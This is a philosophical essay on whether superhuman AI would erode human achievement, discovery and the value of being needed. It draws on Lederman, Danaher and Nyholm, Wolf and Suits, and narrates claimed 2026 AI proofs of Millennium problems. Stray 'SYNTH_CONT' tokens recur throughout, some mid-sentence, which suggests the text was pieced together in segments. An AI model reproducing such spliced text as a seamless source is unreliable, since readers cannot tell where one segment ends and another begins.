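Discovery looks more vulnerable, because only one person can be first. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, Lederman recalls that as a child he saw scientists as heroes and making a discovery as one way for a life to go well. He loved the polar explorers. Roald Amundsen reached the South Pole in December 1911, and Robert Falcon Scott arrived a month later, devastated to have got there "without the reward of priority". If machines make all the worthwhile discoveries, nobody will be able to live the kind of life Lederman admired as a boy.

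Lederman describes how William Shanks calculated π to 707 digits by hand in 1873 but made a mistake at the 527th. Shanks then spent years on a table of the reciprocals of prime numbers that a machine could have made in a day by the 1940s. There will always be more digits of π that nobody has written down, but finding them would console few people for the end of worthwhile discovery.

Lederman was once drawn to this argument but now rejects it. Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin saved thousands of lives, perhaps millions. If we learned that an alien had discovered it thousands of years earlier, we wouldn't think Fleming's life had gone any worse. Lederman concludes that a discovery matters because of the joy it gives the discoverer, the understanding it brings or the practical problem it solves, and not because it came first.

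But the alien in this story never told anyone. Suppose it had landed a few years before Fleming's discovery and shown every hospital how to make penicillin. Fleming might still have noticed the mould, but he would have saved nobody. An AI company that publishes its results is much more like this second alien. Lederman can accept this, because he thinks consequences are what count. His example shows that being first is worth little when the person who comes second still produces all the benefit, but not that people lose nothing when a machine gets there first and tells everyone.

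In medicine that loss is easy to accept, because patients get their cure sooner. In pure mathematics it is less clear what makes up for it. Suppose a forgotten manuscript, unopened for two hundred years, contains a proof of Chu's theorem. Chu loses nothing that matters, and her colleagues still learn the theorem from her. Now suppose instead that OpenAI posts a proof the night before she finishes, and she completes hers without seeing it. She has used her will and reason just as fully and understands the theorem just as well. Her achievement is therefore intact on Bradford's account or Hirji's, but her colleagues no longer need to learn the theorem from her.

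What happened in October was worse than either, because the proof came out while Chu was still in the middle and she never got to finish the work she had planned. She could try to avoid reading it, but she would know that it existed and that her colleagues were discussing it. The machine took an opportunity from her rather than making an existing achievement less valuable, and we can learn little about lost opportunities from Lederman's example.

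Mathematics has one advantage over medicine in that any number of people can come to understand the same proof, and Lederman thinks some understanding is good in itself, even for someone who gets there late. But finding out something nobody knew may have been a large part of what Chu was trying to do. Scott reached the Pole but failed to get there first. He may have had the harder journey, since his men hauled their own sledges much of the way while Amundsen used dogs. He would have had little reason for despair if all he had wanted was to reach the Pole.

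Lederman feels the same way about his own work, despite his arguments. He was trained to produce knowledge, not just to acquire it, and he sympathises with Sedol. He suspects that they both hold values that a later culture will rightly revise. Perhaps it will, but the wish to be first can include both a wish to beat other people and a wish to add to shared knowledge. Losing the competitive wish might not matter much, but the wish to contribute is harder to dismiss as vanity.

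### AI mathematics in late 2026

The evidence on how often machines will get there first changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that one of its systems had solved a problem about the equations of fluid flow, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. According to the proof, a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. OpenAI published the proof both as a paper and in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

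Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the proof in the paper with the Lean version and found that the computer had checked a different argument. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs.

On 26 October OpenAI claimed three more results. It released the AI's output for two of them, so experts could begin to study it. The third was a solution to half of another Clay problem, which asks whether the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics is mathematically sound. The other half remains open. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five outside physicists said on 10 November that they were satisfied, having confirmed that the computer-checked code addressed the right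 problem. But OpenAI had not published the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language, and the physicists didn't claim to understand it fully.

The biggest claim came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, said he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the prime numbers stray as little as possible from a formula that estimates how many there are. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes 17 million lines of Lean code, which independent mathematicians ran through several checking programs the next day. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that two groups then announced "full confidence" in it.

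The Riemann Hypothesis has very probably been proved, but no human-readable proof exists yet, and nobody can yet explain the whole proof. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge held back a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages because he considered it unreadable. Lean can confirm that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but people have to check that this statement is the Riemann Hypothesis. James Maynard of Oxford said he was 98 or 99 per cent confident, according to a newspaper report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. In late November, TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* still advised readers not to treat the proof as confirmed.

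On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a result on fluids stronger than OpenAI's. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* noted that nobody outside their team had checked it.

Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, emerged as a human rival a few hours after Alpöge's announcement. He had worked on the Riemann Hypothesis without AI for almost 12 years. His incomplete 900-page draft takes a completely different approach. His former supervisor called it credible, but TechRadar reports that several people have since used AI to help find possible problems in it.

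Suppose Masullo can repair the proof. It is hard to believe that his 12 years of work would have been worth much more if Alpöge had waited another month. That supports Lederman with a case from pure mathematics, where nobody's life was at stake. But if Alpöge had published 11 years ago, Masullo might never have finished his own proof, and losing the chance to do the work would have been far worse for him than coming second.

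### Will mathematicians become obsolete?

In his Fields Medal lecture in July, Tsimerman forecast superhuman AI that would produce new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, calls this forecast irresponsible, particularly because it demoralises young mathematicians. He wrote in October, after OpenAI's mass release but before the Riemann announcement.

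Klainerman mainly argues that proving theorems was never the chief purpose of mathematics. Niels Abel proved that no general formula built from roots can solve equations of degree five or higher. Évariste Galois then explained why, by studying the symmetries of the solutions. Galois's ideas transformed algebra, and mathematicians have almost forgotten Abel's proof. Klainerman's own field has a complete proof that certain black holes are stable, but it runs to well over two thousand pages, and he can think of no more important goal than a shorter proof that shows why the result is true. Even if machines did all the proving, he says, people would still have to decide which questions matter and invent the concepts that make the answers illuminating.

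This is a good reply to anyone who thinks mathematics is a list of theorems to prove, but it doesn't answer Tsimerman, who predicted that machines would invent concepts too. Klainerman gives reasons to doubt that prediction. Language models learn from finished texts, which leave out the thinking that produced them. People also set the goals that the models are trained to meet, and nobody knows what goal would have led a machine to invent calculus. These are fair doubts, but they don't show that machines could never invent concepts.

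The Riemann proof should be useful evidence, because Tao had said in March that mathematicians valued the problem partly because a proof would probably require new mathematics. Alpöge says he started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement, which used a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. He says he replaced the technique with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. So the idea people can describe came from a person, as Klainerman would expect. But Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps, which may contain new ideas that nobody has understood yet.

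Klainerman's colleague Gregory Conti fears that AI will take away people's reasons to strive and their chances of meaningful achievement. Klainerman replies that solving a problem raises new questions. That is true, but it helps only if people can get to some of those questions before the machines do, so his optimism depends on a forecast as much as Conti's fear does.

### When the machine helps

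Klainerman already uses AI to explain papers, check his calculations and develop approaches that he suggests. Whether a person who works this way still achieves anything depends on what is left for her to do. Danaher and Nyholm ask this question about paid work, and they call a lost chance to achieve an "achievement gap". Machines may replace a worker completely, but often she keeps her job and supervises them, maintains them or follows their instructions. An Amazon warehouse worker, for example, may spend the day walking a route that an algorithm has planned.

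They judge an achievement by four variables. The first is the value of the output. The second is the person's causal contribution, which has to be significant and more than luck. A lottery winner caused her win by buying the ticket, but she didn't achieve it. The third is the effort, time, attention and stress that the person's commitment takes. Past training counts towards this, so a professional marathon runner can achieve more than an amateur who struggles much harder on the day. But making a task harder for no good reason doesn't make it a greater achievement. The fourth is whether the person acts voluntarily. Someone who runs a marathon at gunpoint has still achieved something, though perhaps less than if she had chosen to run.

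Danaher and Nyholm ask for an overall judgement of these rather than combining them into a formula. For example, a researcher might need three years to prove a theorem on her own.

| Variable | AI does none of the work | AI does half | AI does all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of her output | The whole proof | A lot if she had the main idea, little if she checked routine steps | A well-chosen question at most |
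| Causal contribution | She produces the proof by her own competence | She and the AI system produce it together | She starts the process, much as the lottery winner buys a ticket |
| Cost of commitment | Three years | Perhaps eighteen months, or three years on a harder theorem | An afternoon |
| Voluntariness | Full, if nobody makes her work alone | Lower if she has to use AI to keep up with her rivals | Lower for the same reason |

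The middle column covers very different cases. A researcher who thinks of the strategy and leaves the calculations to a machine is supervising it, while one who fills in the details of the machine's strategy is following instructions, even if she works just as many hours. Danaher and Nyholm think the second researcher loses more, because she gives up the independent and creative part of the work.

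Alpöge is a real case somewhere to the right of the middle. The result is about as valuable as mathematics gets, and he worked on it by choice, since he said after graduating that his dream was to solve the problem. He directed the search and supplied a central idea. But he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and he admitted that his account of its part of the argument might make no sense. He does badly on those parts by Bradford's knowledge-based test of competence, but he may do better by von Kriegstein's, since he deliberately worked in a way that made success more likely.

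The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the partnership to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. The comparison helps because a winning jockey has achieved something, even though the horse did the running. Alpöge's achievement seems to be discovering a proof together with a machine. If he comes to understand the proof and writes it up properly, as he intends to, that will be a further achievement.

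People find it harder to say who deserves credit when a machine does everything. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits AI in its title and "mathematicians at OpenAI" in its summary. Danaher and Nyholm discuss a similar question about AlphaGo. Its designers built the program and supervised its use, but its strategies surprised them, so they weren't responsible for particular winning moves. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's staff can take credit for building a system that proves theorems, but not for proof steps that none of them thought of.

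Suppose the researcher could get the proof from a machine in an afternoon but refuses, and spends three years on it instead. If all she wants is the theorem, those years gain her nothing. But if she wants to work it out for herself, they are part of the task, like the weight on a weightlifter's bar. The offer of help removes one of her reasons for making the effort, because the theorem no longer requires it. She loses the difficulty and the exercise of skill only if she accepts.

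Karlan is less worried than Danaher and Nyholm that help from AI will make everything too easy, because most human skills are nowhere near their limits. People who train with AI should go on to do harder things, as each generation of gymnasts has. This is plausible when the machine is a coach, but less so when it can do the harder things too and an employer only wants the result.

Karlan does see a serious threat in that situation, which he calls displacement. Predicting how a protein folds took human skill and ingenuity until a program called AlphaFold learned to do it. People could still learn the skill and might achieve something by doing so, but biology departments paid for the work because it was useful, and Karlan expects them to stop. He also expects AI to help mainly people who already have money and training, leaving them in William's position and others in Judith's. The mathematics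 of 2026 gives some support to this worry about unequal access. OpenAI used an internal model for its October results, and Klainerman was still hoping it would be released so he could use it too.

### Are there really fewer chances to achieve?

Danaher and Nyholm present the achievement gap as the reverse of a "responsibility gap", which occurs when a machine does harm and nobody is to blame. In an achievement gap, something good happens and nobody deserves the praise. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, reports that the philosopher Tigard rejects the comparison because the two problems have different structures. One clear difference is that the victim of a harm may have a right to an explanation or compensation, while nobody has a claim to be given someone to praise. Tigard still accepts that automation may deprive workers of opportunities to achieve something,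 so his objection is more about how to classify the loss than whether it exists.

Scripter asks how large the loss is. Automation could remove some chances to achieve without leaving fewer overall. Only an overall decline would be very alarming, and Danaher and Nyholm don't provide the evidence needed to show that automation will destroy more of these chances than it creates.

Scripter uses doctors to show how total achievement could rise. If an AI system diagnosed cancer better than almost any doctor, the best diagnosticians would lose an achievement, but a rural doctor could save patients who would otherwise have died. He calls it "achievement spread" when a machine takes over a subordinate task and more people succeed at the main one. Doctors would also have more time for surgery, explaining treatments and comforting frightened patients, which he calls an "achievement swap". He says the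 same happened to economists when software took over their calculations, and to bank tellers when cash machines let them spend more time advising customers.

One objection is that the rural doctor now has better tools but contributes little to the cure herself. Scripter imagines technology that lets anyone cure any disease with a touch of the finger, and he agrees that it might well leave no achievement in healing. He thinks real medicine is different because diagnosis is only one task among many, and the others remain hard. This is a reasonable answer for the next few years. Still, if the machine made the decisive diagnosis, the doctor contributed less to saving that patient than if she had made it herself, so the number of lives saved doesn't measure how much each doctor achieved.

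He is also unconvinced by the example of the warehouse worker. He says that choosing a route between shelves was never much of an achievement, and that a worker who follows the algorithm loses autonomy instead. That seems right about warehouses, but a mathematician who fills in the details of a machine's strategy loses some of both achievement and autonomy.

Each of Scripter's swaps requires another task that still needs a person. He borrows his medical example from Kai-Fu Lee, a scientist and investor, who expects doctors to be free for the human tasks "that no machine can do", such as consoling patients. In the post-instrumental world machines can do those too, and a frightened patient might prefer one that is never tired or in a hurry. The doctor could still become very good at consoling people, but no patient would need her to do it.

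## What is lost if nobody needs what people do?

If a doctor who consoles frightened patients stayed at home, a machine would comfort them just as well, and nobody would be worse off. The same could be true of more cheerful work. Sharpe (2023), in the undergraduate thesis *Challenging Utopia*, gives the example of cooking, which people can value both for the meal and for making it. Both would still be possible if every kitchen had a machine that made any dish on request, but the family would eat just as well without the cook.

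Almost anyone can be replaced at work, but people can still be needed. When a nurse resigns, the hospital hires another. Because nurses are scarce, the new one usually leaves a gap somewhere else, so each nurse adds to the total amount of nursing that patients get. If a machine could nurse as well as a person and anyone could copy it, nursing would no longer be scarce, and having one nurse more or fewer would not change anyone's care.

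### Why being needed might be good in itself

Lederman thinks being first to a discovery is worth little, but that service, meaning work that meets other people's significant needs and wants, is clearly good in itself for the person who does it, whether she is a nurse or a banker. He treats this as obvious and doesn't argue for it.

One way to test the claim is to imagine two equally skilful and contented nurses. The first treats real patients, while the second spends her career tending convincing dummies without ever finding out. Most people would say that the first nurse had the better life, but this shows only that it is good to help somebody. Now suppose that a machine would have stepped in whenever the first nurse failed to turn up. It is much less clear that this makes her life any worse. So the appeal of service may come mostly from helping people rather than from being the only help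 they could have had.

The young Karl Marx gave a more elaborate defence in *Comments on James Mill, Éléments D'économie Politique* (1932), written in his Paris notebooks in 1844. He complains that people who produce for a market make things for others only to get something in return, and imagines that they had instead "carried out production as human beings". A baker, for example, would put something of her character into a loaf and enjoy seeing it there. When her neighbour ate the loaf, she would enjoy knowing that her work had met a human need. He would come to feel that she was a necessary part of himself, so she would find herself confirmed in his thought and his love. By expressing her own life she would have helped him to live his, and Marx thinks she would realise her communal nature in doing so. The neighbour would do the same for her with whatever he made.

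If a machine can bake better bread whenever the neighbour wants it, the baker can still put her character into a loaf, and he can still enjoy eating it. But he has less reason to feel that she is necessary to him. Lederman takes this to mean that, on Marx's view in these notes, people could no longer fully realise their nature if nobody needed their work. That seems too strong, because friends can feel necessary to each other without supplying each other with bread. Marx also thought that very little actual work let people realise their nature in this way. He says that under private property, labour is hateful and a torment to the worker. So for most workers, the transition would take away something they might have had under better arrangements, rather than something they have now.

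Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, thinks meaning is a separate good from happiness and morality, and that it arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". For work to give a person's life meaning, she has to care about it, and it has to be worth caring about.

Wolf's main example is Sisyphus, whom the gods of Greek myth condemned to roll a stone up a hill forever. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that the gods took pity on him and injected him with a substance that made him love rolling stones. Wolf thinks his life would still lack something, because his efforts would never achieve anything. People who edited their brains to enjoy a pointless pastime would be in much the same position.

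Wolf then supposes that, unknown to Sisyphus, the rolling stone scares away vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby community. The community now needs him badly, but he doesn't care about the people there, so Wolf doesn't think being needed makes his life any more meaningful. She says something similar about assembly-line workers who know their work is valuable but can't take any pride in it.

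Being needed isn't necessary for a meaningful life. Wolf says devotion to one needy person can give a life meaning just as devotion to many can, but she also allows philosophy and basketball, which needn't benefit anyone in particular. People could therefore live meaningful lives even if nobody needed what they did. She excludes sudoku, though, and the line between sudoku and basketball is hard to draw. Many of the things people did in such a world would fall close to that line.

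Wolf's view still allows for a real loss. Suppose Sisyphus learned that rolling his stone protected people from vultures, came to care about those people and rolled it for their sake. If the gods then killed the vultures, everyone else would be safer, but his work would be futile again. He would have lost that source of meaning, though he might find another.

### A surgeon who makes the outcome worse

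A surgeon operates on 100 patients who would die without an operation, and she saves 95 of them. A machine would have saved 99. She has caused 95 recoveries, but four more people have died than if she had let the machine operate.

The machine would have lost only one patient, so at most one of her 95 survivors would have died in its care. If that patient is someone she saved, the machine would have saved all five she lost. Otherwise it would have saved four of those five and everyone she saved. Either way, four more patients died with her than would have died with the machine.

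How much difference she makes depends on who or what else is available:

| If she did not operate | Patients saved without her | Difference she makes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody would | 0 | 95 more survivors |
| A free colleague would, with a success rate of 90 in 100 | 90 | 5 more survivors |
| The machine would, if it were free | 99 | 4 fewer survivors |
| Nobody would, because the machine is busy with other patients | 0 | 95 more survivors |

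Her achievement, like the value of Lee Sedol's games, shouldn't depend on which machines exist, so it should be measured by the 95 recoveries she causes. But whether anybody needs her and whether she ought to operate depend on the last column, so someone can achieve a great deal while making things worse.

But if the surgeon knows about the machine and wants as many patients as possible to live, she would hand them over to it. If she keeps operating instead, her real aim must be partly that *she* should save them. She may pursue that aim very competently, but it is less admirable than the one she started with.

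Philosophers discussed a version of this problem before people expected machines to replace surgeons. According to *Beneficent Retirement and Academic Successorships*, a 2020 blog post, Saul Smilansky argues that many professionals could help their profession most by leaving it, because someone better would probably replace them. *Must I Retire Now?*, a 2005 blog post, replies that this ignores how employers can assign work. If better doctors take the harder cases, a new arrival moves everyone else to slightly easier ones, and nobody has to retire.

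This is a good reply as long as better doctors are scarce. It would also apply to scarce machines, as in the last row of the table. But if a hospital can have a machine for every operating theatre, the machines can take the easy cases too.

Lang (2014) gives a different reply in *Jobs, Institutions, and Beneficial Retirement*, arguing that jobs are not merely positions for optimising the goals of a profession but also careers, which can offer people security. That seems right about a history teacher whose likely replacement would be slightly better. But a rich society could give the surgeon security without letting her operate, and four deaths in every hundred operations is a great deal of harm for patients to bear for the sake of her career. If she operated on 200 patients a year for 30 years, 240 more of them would die than if the machine had done the work.

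A hospital could keep the surgeon from doing harm by giving her only the operations that she and the machine do equally well. But the patients wouldn't need her, since they would do just as well without her. If she sabotaged every machine, all 100 patients would depend on her again. Nobody thinks that would make her life better, any more than a firefighter's life is better for the fires he has started himself. So being needed is valuable, at best, when the need would have existed anyway, which makes it a strange thing to preserve on purpose.

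### Lederman and the hardline pessimists

Lederman agrees that it would be a loss if people's work were no longer needed. The people he calls hardline pessimists also say that humanity would be worse off on balance and that nothing could make up for the loss. This is the strong reading of the third premise of the original worry.

Lederman replies that pessimists often overlook how bad most work is. Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan, couldn't find a job that left him time for himself, so he cycled to Tibet and back and took up reading philosophy. In 2021 he wrote a post called "Lying Flat is Justice", which inspired a movement among overworked young Chinese. Lederman also quotes John Danaher's view in *Automation and Utopia* that work is "bad for most people most of the time".

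A pessimist can answer that Luo wanted more free time, which is different from wanting nobody to need him. Bad pay, long hours and unpleasant managers are faults of jobs, and someone who hates all three may still be glad that her elderly father depends on her. How people fare without work is a question for studies of unemployment. Still, anyone who claims that humanity would lose on balance has to count everyone's working life, and most are not much like a surgeon's.

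Lederman's second reply is that it is a strange kind of narcissism to regret the end of other people's suffering because it takes away the chance to be a hero. This is a little unfair to the milder pessimists. A father can be glad that his daughter has learned to tie her own shoes and still miss being asked to do it, without wishing she would forget how. But the reply works well against the hardline claim that the loss outweighs all the gains. Anyone who makes that claim has to say we should prefer the world in which people still get cancer, provided that other people are needed to treat it.

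The pessimist might propose reserving only the less urgent needs for people, who would go on mending roofs and teaching history while machines cured cancer. But the machines could mend roofs too, so someone would have to stop them, and a family with a leaking roof might reasonably ask why. If everyone agreed to leave roofs to people for the roofers' sake, roofing would start to look like a game.

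To explain why the loss feels so bad, Lederman describes Val Camonica, the valley in the Italian Alps where his wife's parents live. Chestnuts were once so important there that one village named a street lined with chestnut trees "bread street", and the local dialects have separate words for chestnuts that are boiled, dried, or dried and then boiled. The young people no longer speak the dialects, and some of them buy their chestnuts in a shop. Lederman thinks it is reasonable to grieve for this, but he hasn't heard even the old people wish to go back fifty years, when they were less sure of a meal. So people can grieve for something good while knowing they were right to give it up.

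This is his best reply, because it explains the grief without dismissing it. Chu can mourn the years of quiet thinking and still believe that the world is better with the theorems. But the comparison may understate the loss. The young people of Val Camonica replaced their dialect with Italian, whereas people who were no longer needed for anything would have no other needed work to turn to. And the old people who prefer the present to the past were needed in both, so their preference isn't much evidence about a world in which nobody needs them.

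Lederman's own greatest fear is that he would understand the machines' projects no better than a cockroach understands ours. He works in what he calls "a little backwater of human thought", but he understands enough of the larger effort to feel part of it. His fear is only loosely connected to being needed, since a child who followed the moon landings on television contributed nothing to them but could still feel that they belonged to her.

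Lederman's answer to the hardline pessimists depends on other goods that could compensate for the loss, and love of family and friends comes first among them. His answer would be much weaker if family life also depended on people needing one another's help.

### Would children still need their parents?

Lederman reports Bostrom's argument that loving parents would choose to step aside for an AI nanny. If a mother would sometimes snap at her son and the machine wouldn't, it would be selfish of her to get in its way. The argument has the same form as the case against the surgeon.

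Lederman isn't sure that this argument works. He points out that many of the needs involved in care are small, and that the value people get from helping one another might outweigh the benefit of having a machine do it better. The stakes are lower, since a badly made packed lunch does little harm. But if the mother gains and her son loses, weighing her gain against his loss doesn't entirely answer the charge of selfishness.

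The person being cared for can also have a stake in who does the caring. Wolf gives three examples of things she does out of love: visiting her brother in hospital, helping a friend move a sofa down two flights of stairs, and staying up all night to sew her daughter a butterfly costume. If a machine carried the sofa, the friend would probably be delighted. A machine could make a better costume too, though some daughters would rather wear the one their mother made. But no machine could take over the visit, because it gives her brother an hour with his sister.

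Bostrom regards relationships as one of the more plausible sources of purpose after advanced AI. He suggests that something would be lost if a robot replaced a parent, even if nobody ever noticed. The child would no longer have the relationship he thought he had.

This explains why parents shouldn't hand over a six-year-old to the machine, but it is less clear why they should look after a newborn themselves, since there is no relationship to break off yet. The reason has to be that the relationship is worth starting. It surely is, and the relationship probably starts with the feeding and the bad nights that the machine would have taken over.

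This can justify only so much. Nobody would leave a child with a violent father merely because no one else could be his father. Parenting may also involve less achievement than it does now. If machines handle the tantrums, the reading lessons and the fevers, and a mother keeps the bedtime story, her son still needs her. But she has lost much of the difficult work she could have been proud of doing well.

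### Is a world with nothing left to want always better?

The loss described so far comes from machines that meet needs too well. *Superintelligence odds and ends I* (2014), a blog post about an earlier book by Bostrom, suggests that the trouble may lie in what people want. It discusses a proposal to give AI the values people would hold if they knew more and thought faster, and raises the concern that those values might contradict one another.

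The post starts with a cruder version of Nozick's machine, in which everyone lies in bed alone with electrodes supplying pleasure. According to the post, nearly everyone would reject this because there would be nothing to strive for. It then describes a better future, F1, in which people do have something to strive for, which means they must be missing something. F2 is exactly like F1 except that they have it. F2 must be better, or the thing wouldn't have been worth striving for. If people in F2 are still striving for something else, then F3, where they have that as well, is better again. The post raises the worry that these steps soon lead back to something like the electrodes, and that no future would be good enough, but leaves open how serious the problem is.

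The mistake is in the step from F1 to F2. If striving is itself good, F2 can't be just F1 with one good thing added, because F2 also lacks the striving. A reader of the post, replying in Swedish, similarly suggested that the whole sequence may be good for people, from choosing a goal and running into unexpected trouble to reaching it and looking back on how they have grown.

Suppose people who work towards something are certain to get it eventually. The comparison is then:

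value if they get it at once = value of having it

value if they work for it = value of having it − cost of waiting + value of the work

Working for something is better than being handed it whenever the work adds more value than the wait takes away. To use invented numbers, suppose having a certain theorem is worth 10, waiting for it subtracts 1, and working it out adds 4. People who work for it end up with 13, compared with 10 if someone had handed it to them. For a cure, having it might be worth 1,000, the deaths during the wait might subtract 300, and the work might add 4. Working for it then yields only 704, so everyone should take the cure at once. The regress therefore stops once the remaining goals can wait.

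It is also not obvious that the steps lead back to the electrodes. The people in those beds have no contact with one another, and most of them would want some. A world that supplied everything people lacked would therefore have to include friends, unless someone had first removed the desire for them.

This answer works better for striving than for being needed. A climber who refuses a helicopter bears the delay and gets the benefit of the climb. In medicine the patient waits while the doctor benefits, and her benefit could not reasonably justify keeping him ill. But not every need is a problem better solved in advance. Wolf's brother wants to see his sister, and only a visit from her can satisfy that wish. If someone removed the wish instead, the visit would lose much of its point, and neither would be better off.

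### Will the work really run out?

All this assumes that human effort will become unnecessary. In a July 2026 talk at Google DeepMind, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that people would have the opposite problem for quite a long time. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, Cowen (2026) accepts that AI will be very powerful but expects it to leave people "drenched in meaning", even exhausted by it. He thinks they will have to rebuild every human institution, from think tanks to governments, and calls this the most ambitious task humanity has ever undertaken.

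He doesn't say when the rebuilding will end. Some people he knows at Anthropic expect it to take a year or two, but he thinks they are very wrong because the human parts of any change are slow. The United States took 40 years to distribute electricity properly, though he doesn't think AI will take that long. He is 64 and doubts that he will see the leisure AI eventually brings unless it greatly lengthens his life, which suggests a wait of decades for many people.

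The argument from slowness is persuasive about the near future, so a person starting work now shouldn't assume that she will soon have nothing to do. But it only postpones the problem, and Cowen admits that people may end up playing the flute and petting sheep in some very distant future. He is also describing people who are busy, and busy people aren't always needed. He says that an 18-year-old today would have to work very hard with AI to avoid falling behind. If she works that hard only because everyone else does, the world might do just as well if they all slowed down.

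The jobs Cowen predicts vary in the same way. He expects many people to gather data for AI systems and many to be subjects in medical experiments. A subject may be badly needed, because regulators will want to see a drug tested on real people even if they trust the simulations, but lying in bed while someone measures your blood pressure isn't much of an achievement. Cowen also imagines someone going to Kenya to help build AI into the country's institutions in a way that people there accept, perhaps saving thousands of lives. That would be difficult and would matter to other people, so it comes much closer to what pessimists fear losing.

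One part of his argument could still hold even if machines became better at everything. He thinks people in Peru, for example, will want humans to come and listen to their concerns, whether or not an AI system would do it better. He also expects people to insist on debating for themselves which institutions have legitimate authority. If he is right, people will still be needed in these roles for the same reason that Wolf's brother needs his sister, which is that part of what others want is for a person to do it.

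How much work this leaves depends on whether people keep wanting it. Cowen himself expects believers to ask language models about the Bible, since no priest knows the text as well, and he thinks pastors and rabbis will lose some authority as a result. Fifty years ago, spiritual advice would have seemed like something people would always want from another human being.

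## Can challenges that people choose replace work that is needed?

If nobody needs human surgeons or priests, people can still take up difficult projects that nobody needs done, such as climbing a mountain, playing Go or proving a theorem that a machine has already proved. Many people already do this in their spare time, but in a post-instrumental world these chosen challenges would have to replace needed work entirely.

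Bernard Suits thought that challenges people choose could replace work that is needed. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), a philosophical dialogue, he sides with the grasshopper in Aesop's fable, who played all summer while the ant worked. His case rests on a definition of playing a game, although Ludwig Wittgenstein had denied that all games share a common feature.

### Suits's definition of a game

In short, Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His full definition has three parts, which Thomas Hurka explains in *Games and the Good*, a pair of papers he and Tasioulas wrote on why games are valuable.

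A game needs a goal that someone could describe without mentioning the game. In golf, the goal is for a ball to be in a hole. Winning is different, because nobody can explain breaking par without explaining golf. The Marginalian (2026) also quotes Suits as saying that a player's goal in taking part is not strictly part of the game. So a golfer who plays for money, for exercise or to please her father-in-law is still playing golf.

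The rules then forbid the most efficient ways of reaching the goal. A golfer could carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in the hole, but the rules require her to use clubs and play the ball where it lies. She still tries to be efficient within the rules by taking as few strokes as possible.

Finally, the player has to accept the rules because they make the activity possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine is using an inefficient method, but he isn't playing, because he would rather have the machine. New Statesman (2019) observes that golfers, by contrast, don't wish they could move the ball with their hands.

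An expedition to the South Pole shows how the three parts fit together. Amundsen wanted to stand at the Pole, and he took dogs because they were the best transport he knew of. Aircraft can land there now, so someone who skis to the Pole has ruled out the easy way, and she accepts this because she wants to ski there. Her journey is a game by Suits's definition, but Amundsen's wasn't, even if they covered the same ice, because he had no aircraft to rule out. A post-instrumental world would turn nearly every difficult thing that people went on doing into a game in the same way.

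### Suits's Utopia

Suits imagines a Utopia in which people can instantly get anything they need. One of them could order a house by telepathy but decides to build it by carpentry because that takes more skill. Suits concludes that everyone there would mainly play games, and that playing games is therefore the supreme good.

The last step is not justified, because friends and lovers would still want each other's company in Utopia, and curious people would still want to understand things. Even if games filled everyone's days, this would show only that they were the best activity left, and the utopians might have given up something better.

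Suits's definition of a game may also have a problem. Erspamer and Ridge argue that *The Grasshopper* contains a contradiction that nobody noticed for 43 years. Games need inefficiency, but Suits defines inefficiency in a way that rules it out in Utopia. This looks repairable. Inefficiency normally means using more of a scarce resource than necessary, and nothing in Utopia is scarce. But making something by carpentry is still harder there than making it by telepathy, so utopians can play games if the rules only have to forbid the easier means.

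Suits himself raises a more serious doubt at the end of the book. The utopians come to feel that if their lives are merely games, those lives are hardly worth living. So they persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than houses made by machines, and that scientific problems solved long ago still need solving. They turn against the machines and ban them. In time everyone forgets that carpentry and science were games and comes to believe that humanity's survival depends on them.

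On one reading, the utopians already had the best life there is but were too used to work to see it, as Keynes thought his idle contemporaries were. On another, they had noticed something that games lack. To choose between them, we need to know what makes success in a game valuable.

### How a trivial goal can be worth reaching

Hurka argues that getting a ball into a hole can be good in itself, even though little depends on whether it is there, because the rules make it difficult and difficult activities are good as such. His student Bradford also bases her account of achievement on difficulty, but she identifies difficulty with effort, while he identifies it mainly with complexity and skill. He therefore doesn't have to admire the writer who injects himself with capsaicin so that writing takes more effort.

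He illustrates the idea with a simple model:

value of an achieved goal = 1 + number of other goals achieved as means to it

Suppose a climber reaches a summit by setting up two camps, and each camp requires two smaller tasks. The four tasks are worth 1 point each, the camps 3 each and the summit 7, for a total of 17. Seven unrelated tasks would be worth only 7. If a storm forces her to turn back just below the summit, she loses 7 points and keeps 10. A helicopter passenger who reaches the same summit without any intermediate steps gets 1.

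Hurka calls the numbers artificial and would adjust them to give more credit for variety and precision and less for repetition. The model still explains why success matters, which is hard to explain on Bradford's account, but it doesn't cover brute strength. A weightlifter with worse technique may win because he is stronger, and Hurka admits he isn't sure why people admire this but not pie-eating contests.

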